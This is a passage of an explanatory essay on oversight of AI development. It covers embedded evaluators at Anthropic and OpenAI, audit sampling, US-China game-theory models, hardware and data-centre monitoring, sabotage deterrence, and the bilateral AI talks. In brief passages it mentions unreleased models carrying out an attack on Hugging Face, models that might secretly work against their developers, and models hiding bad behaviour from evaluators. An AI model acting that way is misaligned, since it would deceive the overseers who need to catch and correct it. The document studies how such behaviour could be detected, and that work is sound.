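Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power companies devote to AI researchers. An outsider who left that computing power out of this example would put the factor at only 2.6. The same progress would then seem to have taken less effort than it did, so the loop would look stronger than it was.

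Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its total research spending together with its own price index, but companies could distort these figures too. If spending tripled while prices halved, research effort would have risen sixfold, but a company could report only a threefold rise by claiming that prices had not changed. Yearly figures would also arrive too late to stop a breach, so they are more useful for choosing a limit than for enforcing it.

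### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can check a company's figures against its records. With an employee's access, the evaluator could read the logs of a computing cluster, ask an engineer what a training run was for and test a model months before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing finished models could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but unreleased models carried out the attack, which supports its argument.

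Outsiders had already gained access to some unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used them. The companies then decided which of that information METR could publish.

Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports, though it may ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models'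 architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the request was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker commitment.

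The evaluators at OpenAI have different tasks. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

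OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. If an employee reported a hidden training run, Apollo would have a lead but might be unable to publish the claim.

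### Who pays, and what evaluators would miss

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors answer to a government agency. The banks may pay for supervision through fees, but the agency chooses the supervisors and can order a bank to change what it does. AI companies choose their own evaluators, who can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run.

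A company could also replace an evaluator it disliked, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits, which would use their own money. A government could go further by charging every company a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

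Six people can examine only a small part of what a large AI company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell calls METR's team a pilot and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Random checks would help. If one experiment in 100 broke the rules, an evaluator who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If one in 10,000 did, the evaluator would need to examine about 30,000 to have the same chance.

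That calculation assumes the evaluator has a complete list of experiments and can recognise a breach. Evaluators inside one office would not see chips the company rented through a partner. They could also misjudge an experiment with an ambiguous purpose, or miss a model's bad behaviour if the model hid it from everybody.

Giving evaluators good access does not ensure that anyone acts on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve had legal powers over the bank that METR does not have over Anthropic.

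### A game between the United States and China

Rival states are unlikely to give each other's inspectors access to an employee's laptop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, played once, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

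The numbers below are invented to show how this can happen. Each cell gives yearly growth in the United States, then in China.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 5%, 5% | 1%, 6% |
| United States sabotages | 6%, 1% | 2%, 2% |

Whatever China does, the United States grows one percentage point faster by sabotaging. China can reason the same way, so both end up with 2 percent growth when they could have had 5. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes a similar dilemma, where each country is tempted to develop AGI as quickly as it can.

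Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation possible because players can threaten to retaliate, the same kind of threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If each country would respond to any sabotage by sabotaging the other forever, the payoffs above make cooperation stable as long as there is at least a 25 percent chance each year that the game continues for another. But Root finds that repetition makes competition between the two countries worse, as do the chance of a pre-emptive strike and the prospect that AGI will produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance.

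A permanent lead could explain why punishment fails. Suppose a country that sabotages a cooperating rival has a probability w of gaining a lead so large that the rival can never retaliate. The saboteur then keeps growing at 6 percent. Otherwise, both sabotage from then on. If q is the chance that the game continues for another year, cooperation is stable only if

q × (1 − w) ≥ 0.25

If the game is 90 percent likely to continue each year, cooperation breaks down once w exceeds 72 percent. A country that expects AGI to settle the contest has little to fear from later punishment.

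In Root's final version, the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI accumulate over time and could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, sabotage gains a country only one point of growth, so the country would end up worse off if sabotage increased these dangers enough to outweigh that gain. Each country would still have to recognise the danger and believe that its rival did too.

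### Counting chips and watching data centres

Two countries could check an agreement by monitoring hardware, which is harder to hide than software. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and record who bought it. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses about 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as 120,000 American homes, and satellites can spot its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

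Inspectors need more than satellites to find out what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps records of the whole run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check whether the records matched the snapshots. The two countries would have to trust the equipment that made the snapshots and prevent inspectors from using it to steal models.

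Hardware monitoring is best at detecting large training runs. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would use about 7.5 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary factory. If better algorithms continued to cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, those chips could do after two years what 45,000 could do at the start. Inspectors would also struggle to tell some training from ordinary use, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Registration would also miss chips that companies bought before it began.

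### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a deterrent that does not depend on a treaty. If a state seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs and, as a last resort, attack the data centres. No state would then expect to gain by seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

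In Root's game, sabotage is the bad outcome, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of it would be enough to deter states. The threat works only if states can tell when a rival has broken a limit. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of secretly doing so in a given year, and intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of breaches but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Nearly three in four of their alarms would be false. A country that acted on a false alarm would be attacking a rival that had kept its word, and the rival might retaliate.

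The threat could also undermine monitoring. A state that expected attacks might bury its data centres or scatter its chips among small sites, which would make them harder to inspect as well as harder to hit. It might also hurry to finish before its rival could strike. Accidents could also be mistaken for attacks. If a Chinese company had owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, American officials might have taken the incident for sabotage.

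### Would slowing down let China win?

Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would let China catch up. TechRadar's September article, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told a summit of Pacific countries in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

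China has criticised the American calls to slow down. When Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. President Xi Jinping presents China as a supporter of shared, open-source AI, and said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". This position neither commits China to a limit on the speed of AI development nor rules one out.

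Lifland and colleagues expect American limits to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. These companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and they could also steal algorithms and models.

For example, suppose American companies advance by 10 points a year on some scale of capability, and Chinese companies advance by 6 through their own work. Copying adds another half a point a year for every point the Chinese companies are behind. When they are 8 points behind, copying adds 4 points a year, so both groups advance by 10 and the gap stays at 8.

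Now suppose American companies slow to 8 points a year. China keeps its old speed at first, because it still has plenty to copy. As the gap shrinks, copying adds less, until the gap settles at 4 points and China also advances by 8 a year. The American limit has slowed China but also halved the American lead. If American companies slowed to 5 points a year, China would overtake them.

Both sides are therefore partly right, and much depends on security. If better protection halved the rate of copying, American companies could slow to 8 points a year and keep their 8-point lead. The share of China's progress that comes from copying is uncertain, and the smaller that share, the less an American limit would slow China.

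### What the talks have produced

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold AI talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the talks would cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

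Before the next summit, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could later help each country judge whether the other was keeping to a limit on capability. The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but a country racing in secret would have no reason to use it.

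Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency's account was more general, quoting Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence.

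The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would be hard to verify, since it concerns how officers use a system rather than anything an inspector could count.

The United States and China have not settled their dispute over chips. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China shortly before the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that restrictions would continue. These limits may slow China's AI development without its consent, but they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder for outsiders to count. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as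 trade, tech disputes linger*.
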